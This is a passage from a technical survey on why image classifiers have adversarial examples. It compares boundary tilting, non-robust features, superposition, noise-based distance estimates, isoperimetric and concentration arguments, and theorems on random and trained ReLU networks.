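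Shamir and colleagues described "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" above and below the manifold, which a network labels confidently although they don't look like the classes it assigns. Near a single image, the dimpled model is therefore consistent with the half-space view. The two differ over longer distances along the manifold, where the boundary must bend to pass below one class and above another, so the dimpled model predicts some curvature, concentrated in directions along the manifold. It does not yet explain transfer, which the group listed as the main open problem.

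### Features that predict the label

In both the boundary tilting and dimpled manifold explanations, the directions that lead to errors are by-products of training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these directions contain real information about the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn both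 robust and non-robust features.

An example with two input values shows how a useful feature can tilt a boundary. Suppose the first value averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both follow bell curves and vary independently. A classifier that uses only the first value gets 84% of images right, and one that uses only the second gets 97.7%. The best classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance (weights of 1 and 40) and gets 98.7% right.

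This boundary is flat, and its normal makes an angle of 83 degrees with the line between the class averages. Each average is a distance of about 1 from the boundary along that line, but only 0.125 by the shortest path. The tilt is as steep as in Tanay and Griffin's least regularised SVM, but here it comes from using the data in the best possible way, without overfitting.

The two explanations make different predictions about what a second network could learn from adversarial perturbations. If tilting comes from overfitting, the network should learn nothing useful about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made a trained network choose that class, and stored the altered picture with the target as its label. A picture that still looked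 like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network reached good accuracy on the ordinary test set. In one version of the training set, the targets were random, so the visible content of a picture had no relation to its label, and guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the other, each class always had the same wrong target, so a network that relied on the visible content would systematically misclassify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws attention to this second version because it means that a network can learn non-robust features even when the visible features indicate a different class.

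They also ran the reverse test. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the pictures instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. This is good evidence that fragility depends partly on which features the training data contain, not only on the training method.

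Shamir and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for the result of training on the mislabelled set. The first network's boundary passes a short distance ε below the cat images and ε above the dog images. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each dog up by 2ε, and gives each the opposite label. A new network's boundary first clings to these displaced images, then forms dimples that put each image on the side matching its new label. This leaves the boundary in nearly the same place as the first network's. Shamir and colleagues considered this account complementary to the one based on non-robust features, and linked those features to directions off the manifold.

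That link holds only if "off the manifold" includes directions in which natural images vary a little. If natural images don't vary at all in some direction, every cat and dog image has the same value along it, so it cannot predict the label. An autoencoder that compresses an image of a digit to 16 numbers leaves out many directions with small but real variation, and useful non-robust features could be among them.

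The features account doesn't imply a particular shape for the error region, because a feature can be any function of the image. The errors fill a half-space in the two-value example, but a curved feature would give a curved boundary. The account fits badly with separate pockets around each image, because a useful feature has to mean much the same thing across many images. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the account also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features, so a perturbation that flips a feature for one will often fool the other.

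### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. A network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the construction. They wrote that they had shown that useful non-robust features cause adversarial examples but had not ruled out other causes, such as boundary tilting.

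The reply refutes the strongest reading of their title, that all adversarial examples are features. The evidence from the mislabelled training set still stands, because a new network could not have learned to classify photographs from perturbations that contained no information about them. It remains unclear how often commonly used attacks exploit each kind of weakness, and a construction designed to avoid useful features cannot settle that.

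*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls adversarial examples that use no feature "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. These bugs can fill a half-space as well as a pocket. In the pixel-copying example, the weights (1, −1, 1, 0) let an adversary do damage by pushing copies of the same pixel in opposite directions. No natural image varies that way, so the differences between copies contain no information about the class, but the boundary is still flat. Whether a perturbation uses a feature is therefore a separate question from whether it leads into a pocket. Transfer could help answer the first, since a fault peculiar to one set of weights should seldom fool another network.

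### Features stored in overlapping directions

Research from 2025 traces the sensitive directions to how networks store what they have learned. A layer with d units has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If it has to represent more features than that, some must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Let feature i have activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. When the network reads feature j, it gets

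aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one natural image. An adversary can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the adversary raises each activation by 0.05, the reading changes by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument of 2014, with features in place of pixels.

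Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the overlap by changing how rare each feature was in the training data, because such a network stores more features when each is rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features. In one pair of networks, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

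Their evidence from a full-sized image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they could not change its superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into a few active features at a time, and these reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. PGD images also activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. Both results are consistent with less overlap in robust networks, but neither measures overlap directly.

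Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the right answer is known for every possible input. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network passed the evidence through a layer that could have fewer units than there were classes. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. When it had fewer units, attacks succeeded, and their directions had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Such close agreement is to be expected, because the network is linear and the attack, PGD, follows its gradient, which is the predicted direction.

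When the input values were unrelated to each other, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. On this explanation, the shared directions come from the data, as in the features account, but the fragility has a different source. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature is robust or non-robust because of how it varies in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be either, depending on which other features the network stores in overlapping directions.

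Superposition is also compatible with the half-space view. The boundaries between classes in the linear network are exactly flat, and the overlaps determine their orientation. Stevinson and colleagues therefore described their work as a refinement of the linear explanation. They claimed that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

They tested the explanation on vision transformers, a widely used type of image classifier. For each attack, they measured how the scores changed for every class except its source and target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlap between class directions in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, with only two units before the ten class scores, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's accuracy was 58.7%. With ten units, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-unit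 network, so this overlap can account for only a small part of how they worked. Overlaps in earlier layers might account for more, but measuring them requires first identifying the features those layers store.

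## 2018–2019: predicting the nearest error from errors in random noise

Boundary tilting, the dimpled manifold and superposition are proposed explanations of why errors lie close to images, but none of them predicts the distance. In 2019, Ford and colleagues estimated it from the classifier's error rate on images with random noise added, which anyone can measure without running an attack. Their estimate assumes that the error region is a half-space, so comparing it with the distance to the errors that a gradient search finds tests that assumption.

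### From a noise error rate to a distance

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from a correctly classified image, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The part of the noise along the normal again follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so it carries the image across the boundary with probability

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where μ is the noise error rate. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

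Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so d is positive. Ford and colleagues acknowledged that Fawzi and colleagues had already noticed this relationship for linear classifiers.

For example, suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it determines how long the noise is. In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the typical length is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. So if the boundary is flat, a 1% error rate on changes that large implies an error very close to the image.

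The distance d also grows slowly as the classifier improves. Cutting the noise error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles d, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

### How large a pocket would have to be

Small pockets cannot produce an error rate of 1%. Take a ball of radius 1, more than four times the predicted distance, and centre it on the image, where the noise is densest. A noisy copy lands inside if the squared length of the noise is at most 1. Dividing by σ² turns this into a condition on the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal numbers, which averages 3,072 but would have to be at most 100. A standard tail bound for such sums (the chi-squared distribution) limits the probability to

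(z·e^(1−z))^(n/2), with z = 100/3,072.

That is about 10⁻¹⁶³⁹. A ball of the same size anywhere else contains even less of the noise, so it would take more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ such pockets to reach 1%.

A larger pocket accounts for more of the errors in noise, but it must not contain the image itself, which the classifier gets right. If a ball of radius r just touches the image, a noisy copy lies inside it only when the noise extends at least σ²n/(2r) towards the ball's centre. For this to happen 1% of the time, that distance must be 2.33σ, which gives a radius of about 66. The longest diagonal of the space of valid CIFAR-10 images is 55. Any single ball of errors that accounts for the noise errors is therefore bigger than the whole space of images, and its surface is nearly flat at the scale of the noise.

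### Five classifiers compared with the formula

The average distances and noise error rates published in 2013 did not fit a single flat boundary, possibly because some digits lay much closer to the boundary than others. Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each test image separately. They found the noise level σ at which the classifier got 1% of the image's noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to look for the nearest error and compared its distance with the predicted 2.33σ.

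Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on noisy images. For ImageNet, they tested an ordinary Inception v3 and one trained on noisy images. Each plotted point showed the medians for 50 images, and most points lay close to the predicted line. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from a linear model with the same noise error rate, so there is no need to suppose that the decision boundary has strange properties.

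The agreement is good evidence, with some limitations. The distances are upper bounds, because PGD can miss closer errors. The search also stopped at a length of 1, so it could not confirm larger predictions. Medians over 50 images can hide individual images that fit badly.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with errors further away than predicted. Flat boundaries could also produce this gap, because the formula assumes one boundary and a ten-category classifier has nine around the correct region. If all nine were flat, equally distant and perpendicular to each other, only about 0.11% of the noise would fall beyond each one when the total error rate was 1%. The nearest error would then be 3.06σ away, about 30% above the line. An attack that misses the nearest error would also make the measured distance too large.

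Agreement with the line doesn't prove that the boundary is flat in every direction, either. Suppose the boundary bends away from the image with curvatures κ₂, κ₃, …, κₙ in the directions perpendicular to the normal, counted as negative where it bends towards the image. The noise then meets the boundary, on average, at a distance of about

d + ½σ²(κ₂ + κ₃ + … + κₙ).

Only the sum of the curvatures affects the noise test. With σ = 0.1 and equal curvature in every direction, the radius of curvature must be at least about 660 to keep the prediction within 10%. But ten directions with a radius of curvature of only 3 would shift the result by less than 0.02, and bends towards the image can cancel bends away from it. The test therefore shows that the boundary is very flat on average, but doesn't rule out sharp curvature in a few directions. Later studies measured such directions one by one.

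### Cross-sections through noise errors

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices, each passing through an image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with PGD. In their two main examples, both errors lay in the same connected region, whose edge was nearly straight. These slices reach further than the earlier ones drawn at the scale of d. In the CIFAR-10 example, the noise has a typical length of 2.22, 14 times the distance to the PGD error.

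The table compares the formula's predictions with the distances they found. In the first two rows, both figures are for a single wrong label. The third row, from the paper's appendix, covers every wrong label.

| Image | σ | Noise error rate | Distance by the formula | Distance found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda, errors labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |
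| CIFAR-10, all errors | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

For the first image, the paper prints a prediction of 0.081, but the formula gives 0.115 for the reported error rate of 0.21%. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so a decimal point was probably misplaced in the reported rate or in calculating the prediction. If 0.21% is correct, the formula's prediction is more accurate than the paper suggests.

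The poodle error is closer than predicted, but this could happen even with flat boundaries. Some noisy copies may cross the boundary between "panda" and "miniature poodle" but get a third label that scores higher than both. The share labelled "miniature poodle" would then be smaller than the share that crossed this boundary, so the distance calculated from it would be too large.

An attack that accepted any wrong label found another error near the same panda, an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain Φ(−0.024/0.08), or 38%, of the noisy copies. The paper gives the share labelled "miniature poodle" but not, even in its appendix, the total for all wrong labels. If the network misclassified more than a third of the noisy pandas, the half-space account holds and this panda was very close to a boundary. If the total was nearer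 0.1%, the indri region must be far narrower than a half-space at the scale of the noise, and the formula overestimates the distance to the nearest error by a factor of ten. We cannot tell which is true from the published figures, so the panda does not support the half-space account as clearly as its slice suggests.

The appendix contains a stronger test, on the CIFAR-10 image in the last row of the table. Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of noise errors. Each was about 2.8 from the image, but their average was only 0.33 away, because the random parts of the noise mostly cancelled. The network still misclassified the average, as it would if the errors filled a half-space, since the average of any points in a half-space is also in it. If the errors had been in pockets scattered in different directions, averaging them should have given a point closer to the image that the network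 classified correctly.

Another slice, through the image and two noise errors, shows no boundary close to the image. This is also compatible with a half-space, because the direction from the image to each noise error is almost perpendicular to the boundary's normal. No direction in the slice points straight at the boundary, so a flat boundary 0.106 away would appear about 1.7 away. In another slice, which looks less simple than the two main examples, the PGD error and the noise error have different wrong labels and lie in separate regions.

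### An exception on MNIST

The clearest exception is an adversarially trained MNIST network that Madry and colleagues released. Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy under several kinds of random change, but did not plot it against the line. "Pepper" noise blackens random pixels, and random bending distorts the image slightly. The last column shows accuracy under Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most.

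| MNIST network | Unaltered digits | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | Pepper noise | Random bending | Noise in 100 main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.9% | 81.4% | 89.5% | 63.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.4% | 78.2% | 27.5% | 93.2% | 47.1% |

Adversarial training made the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues more resistant to small worst-case changes but much less accurate in Gaussian noise. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave average distances to the nearest error of 1.3 for an ordinary network and 5.0 for the adversarially trained one. They expected the true distance for the adversarially trained network to be somewhat smaller, because attacks may miss the nearest errors. The formula for predicting these distances from errors in noise, applied roughly to the average error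 rates, gives 0.56 for the ordinary network and 0.23 for the adversarially trained one, so it wrongly predicts that the adversarially trained network has the nearer errors.

Ford and colleagues attributed the exception to thresholding. The network seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which breaks the assumption of linearity. Suppose every pixel of a digit is fully black or white and the threshold is at one half. An adversary who changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 then flips none of them, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 flips about 5%, or 37 pixels. Thresholding therefore protects against many small changes but not against a few large ones, so the error rate in noise no longer predicts the distance to the nearest error.

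### Noise as a check on defences

If error regions are half-spaces, a defence that moves errors further from an image must also lower the error rate in noise around that image. Ford and colleagues used this to check several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and randomly resizing and padding the image. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made gradients uninformative, so attacks missed errors that were still there. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring that accuracy needs no gradient, so the developers could easily have discovered the problem this way. Ford and colleagues proposed error rates in noise as a practical way to evaluate defences.

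The MNIST network shows that a defence can help against small max-norm changes and still do worse in noise, so a poor result in noise is a reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove that it fails.

The link between the two kinds of robustness also weakens for changes that do not resemble independent noise. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised accuracy from 62.8% to 81.8% under speckle noise but lowered it from 92.2% to 77.0% under contrast changes. The half-space formula covers only noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. A contrast change moves an image along one particular path, and the formula does not determine how near the boundary is along that path.

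### The isoperimetric inequality

The formula for d is exact for half-spaces, but a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error sets of any shape. The oldest isoperimetric result is that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that noise lands in the set, and the optimal shape is then a half-space.

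Let E be the error set and μ the probability that a noisy copy of an image lands in it. Now enlarge E by adding every point within a distance t of it. The inequality states that a noisy copy lands in the enlarged set with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

For a half-space the probability is exactly this, because enlarging a half-space by t moves its boundary by t. Every other shape with the same μ grows at least as fast. When t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the expression equals Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given noise error rate, a half-space therefore gives the largest possible median distance from noisy copies to an error.

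If any classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies must be within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary, where the errors fill a half-space, is the most robust in this sense, because pockets or any other shape with the same error rate would bring the errors closer to the noisy copies. Errors close to noisy images are therefore not evidence of a badly shaped boundary.

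The inequality applies to noisy copies and does not limit how far the clean image is from an error. Suppose errors surround a CIFAR-10 image, starting at a distance of 5.7 in every direction. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would be errors, as with the half-space, but the clean image would be 5.7 from the nearest error instead of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error. Errors can also be closer to the clean image than the formula predicts, because a thin spike of errors could reach almost to the image while containing almost no noisy copies. For the clean image, the formula is therefore supported by the measurements, not by the inequality.

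Ford and colleagues compared the same five classifiers with the theoretical limit. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. The results were close to the limit for all five. The surrounding error set would give a distance of 0.16 where a half-space gives 0.23, so this is some evidence against errors that surround the image at the scale of the noise. The evidence is weaker because PGD tends to overestimate distances.

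The inequality also implies that large gains in robustness for noisy images require an extremely low error rate in noise. Even with strong noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for most noisy copies to be at least a distance of 5 from the nearest error. Training on noise leaves the rate far higher than this. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

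### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues had proved a similar result for the data themselves, with no added noise, in a paper that first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their classifier had to determine which of two concentric spheres a point was on, so the right answer was known for every input. Half of the points were on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3. The main experiments used spheres in 500 dimensions.

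A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million others. A PGD search that kept each altered point on its own sphere, so that its correct label could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. The errors lay on the data manifold, so adversarial examples do not have to leave it.

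The explanation is again a theorem about the best possible shape. Among all error sets that cover a given share of a sphere, the one with the largest average distance to other points is a cap, the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore begins only 2.33/√n above the equator, and nearly all points are close to the equator. More generally, if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about

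Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For μ = 1% and n = 500 this is 0.10. The first network made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate was too low to measure but probably below about 3 in 10 million. A cap of that size would give an average distance of 0.22, so the network's errors, at 0.18, were somewhat closer than the theorem requires.

Gilmer and colleagues compared more networks with this limit by training 60, using three designs and five amounts of training data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. These networks included one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters and one with a single hidden layer of units that square their input.

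The squaring network makes it possible to see how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network classifies every point correctly if all the α's are between 0.59 and 1. For a typical point on the inner sphere each zᵢ² is about 1/n, so the sum is close to the average of the α's. If that average is 0.8, the network gets almost every point right even when many individual α's are far too large or too small. Errors occur only where an unusual amount of a point's length lies along badly fitted axes. After training on a million points, well over half of the 500 α's were outside the correct range, yet 20 million test points revealed no errors.

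With 50 million training points, the same network learned a boundary with every α in range, so it had no adversarial examples. High dimension alone therefore does not make adversarial examples unavoidable, and the theorem applies only when the classifier still makes some errors.

Slices through the first network's input space also show that a random cross-section can hide errors. The boundary looked almost ideal in a random slice, but in a slice spanned by two adversarial directions, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such errors were too rare to appear in the test.

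### Do such theorems explain errors on real images?

Both theorems depend on concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if almost all of its probability lies within a short distance of any set that holds a non-negligible share of it. If natural images were distributed this way, every classifier with a small test error would have errors close to most images. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable under such assumptions. Researchers have to measure whether photographs satisfy them.

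Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that they do not hold for MNIST. They constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. Its normal lay along the direction in which digits vary most. Their ordinary convolutional network had a test error of 0.7%, yet its errors were on average 1.3 away, so a theorem based on test error alone could not explain why they were so close. A second half-space, with its normal along a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away. Both sets are half-spaces, so the difference in distance comes from the orientation of the boundary relative to the data, as in boundary tilting.

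*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) extended the question to other image collections, by searching for sets that contain a given share of the images but have as few others as possible within reach of a perturbation. It concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" why classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, repeated the search with half-spaces as the candidate sets. On artificial Gaussian data, where theory gives an exact answer of 84.13%, their method found 84.18%. On real images it found much less concentration than the earlier search had:

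| Images | Limit on each pixel's change | Share in the error set | Share in or within reach of it, 2019 search | The same, half-space search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5–6% | 17.5% | 8.0% |

By this estimate, a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets about 5% of test images wrong could in principle resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on 93.7% of images. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled a network on 89% of digits with a single gradient step, limited to 0.25 per pixel. Concentration accounts for errors on less than 2% of digits, even at a limit of 0.3. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration should not be considered the main cause of adversarial examples on these datasets.

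The estimate shows that a suitably placed error set exists, but nobody knows whether training could produce a classifier that errs only on that set. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that realistic limits must also account for how the images are labelled, which their concentration alone doesn't capture.

Zhao (2026) takes a similar view of the sphere theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Zhao describes the theorem as a warning about geometry and answers "likely not by itself" to the question of whether it explains practical adversarial examples. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and they may lie near a structured manifold of much lower dimension.

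These doubts do not affect the inequality for noisy images. The noise an experimenter adds to a photograph is Gaussian no matter how natural photographs are distributed, so a classifier that misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies must have errors close to at least half of those copies.

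## 2020–2026: how flat the boundary is

The 2019 noise tests were consistent with a boundary that is flat on average, but they could not rule out sharp bends in a few directions. From 2020, several groups tried to prove results about how a network's score changes near an input, starting with untrained networks with random weights. Others measured the boundary's curvature in trained networks.

### Untrained networks are nearly linear

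Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before and the sign of the single output gives the class. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x, following the gradient along a path of length about ‖x‖/√n flips the sign, where n is the input dimension (ignoring logarithmic factors).

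The proof does not assume that the network is nearly linear. If x has length √n, the output is at most about √(log n). A short move switches off few of the active units, so the gradient's length stays above a fixed constant everywhere within a distance of about √(log n) of x. Following the gradient at every step therefore brings the output to zero within roughly that distance, though the path may have to turn.

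Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that no turning is needed in a network with one hidden layer. Its output is

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k,

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is their response, for example a ReLU. Each w is a random vector of length about 1, and each a is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Take ReLU units and an input of length √n, which is 55 for n = 3,072.

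The output is typically about 0.7 in size, whatever n and k are. Each w·x follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the k terms have random signs, so their sum grows only like √k, and dividing by √k cancels that growth.

The gradient also has constant length. About half the units are active, and each active unit contributes its vector w with a random sign. These vectors are almost perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is about k/2. Dividing the sum by √k gives the gradient a length of about 0.7 as well.

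If the gradient stayed the same, the output would reach zero after a step of about 0.7/0.7 = 1, less than 2% of the input's length. The gradient changes along the way because each ReLU unit switches on or off when its w·x changes sign. A typical step of length 1 turns the input by only 1/55 of a radian, which switches about 0.6% of the units and changes the gradient by about 11% of its length. This change is small enough that one short, straight step flips the output's sign.

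By the same count, the function is nearly linear around each input but bends strongly over the distance between inputs. Between two perpendicular inputs of length 55, which are 78 apart, half the units switch and the gradient turns by about 60 degrees.

The proof has to cover every direction at once. For ReLU units, it requires k to be somewhat larger than n but less than exponential in n. In tests on 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs, a single step always flipped the sign once n and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although deeper ones had to be larger. Bubeck and colleagues presented their theorems as confirming the 2014 linear hypothesis.

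They also found that in an untrained ReLU network, the direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ is a universal perturbation. It works for every input, although the sign of the step depends on the input. The gradient at any input contains about half of the terms in this sum, so it makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the full sum. A step along the sum therefore needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as one along the gradient.

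Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the output equals the gradient's dot product with the input:

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x = ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos θ.

With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction relative to x. In high dimensions, it is therefore almost perpendicular to x, and the cosine of the angle θ between them is typically about 1/√n. This is why the boundary is close to x. If the function is nearly linear, the distance to a change of sign is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, or about ‖x‖/√n. Most of the proof shows that the function is nearly linear.

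The theorem's proof requires impractically wide networks. The narrowest layer must have at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with C = 1, one hidden layer and D = 3,072, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ units. The experiments with up to six hidden layers are better evidence about networks of ordinary size. Depth also matters. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with n, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

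*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions ψ, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the corresponding claim for convolutional networks.

An untrained network has not learned to classify anything, so these theorems describe changes in the sign of its output, not errors. They show that a change of sign can lie close to almost every input without pockets. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that training preserves it only partly, since the gradient in their trained networks changed by more than 250% on the way to an adversarial image.

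### Theorems about trained networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They studied two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The m training examples all have length √n and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

It is easy to build a robust network for such data by giving each training example its own hidden unit, which responds to that example and to none of the others. Changing the sign of this network's output at a training example takes a perturbation of at least about √n/4, or 14 for n = 3,072.

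Vardi and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems had shown that once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, the weights head towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, or towards a point that may meet only the necessary conditions for that minimum. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network that meets these conditions is fragile.

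A linear classifier shows where the fragility comes from. Suppose the examples x₁, …, xₘ are exactly perpendicular and have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. The smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of 1 on the correct side is

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ)/n.

For m examples in n dimensions, the classifier's weight vector has length √(m/n), so the boundary is √(n/m) away from every example. With 1,024 examples in 3,072 dimensions, that distance is only 1.7. The perturbation moves the input slightly towards every example of the other class and slightly away from every example of its own, and the effects of these m small moves on the classifier's output add up. Vardi and colleagues' theorem gives a distance of the same order for the ReLU network, using a perturbation in the same direction, whatever the network's width.

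A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, makes the network misclassify every training example. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it also works on any other network of this type trained on the same data. Small pockets of error around individual examples would not explain why one perturbation works on all of them or why it transfers between networks.

But the theorem's assumptions are strong. It applies to at most about n/3 examples, even if they are exactly perpendicular. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and photographs are far from perpendicular. A second version allows more data if few examples have a score of exactly 1 in the trained network. In experiments with many more examples than dimensions, the same small perturbation still changed almost every label. The theorem also concerns training examples, while the usual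 worry is about new ones.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, addressed that last limitation. Their data come in clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, and every example in a cluster has the same label. They proved that gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new examples well, but that a perturbation much shorter than √n can change its answers on them. There is another network with the same design whose answers change only under perturbations of order √n. Again, a single perturbation works on different inputs and different networks.

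Frei and colleagues allow a large training set but few clusters. When n = 3,072, their condition permits at most nine, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and 78 apart, with each example only about 1 from its centre. The condition permits more clusters as n grows, so the theorem describes a tendency in very high dimensions more than it describes CIFAR-10.

These theorems about trained networks show that there is an error near each input, but not how curved the boundary is. Half-spaces would explain well why a single direction leads to errors from every example, but a curved boundary could also lie a short distance away in that direction from each one.

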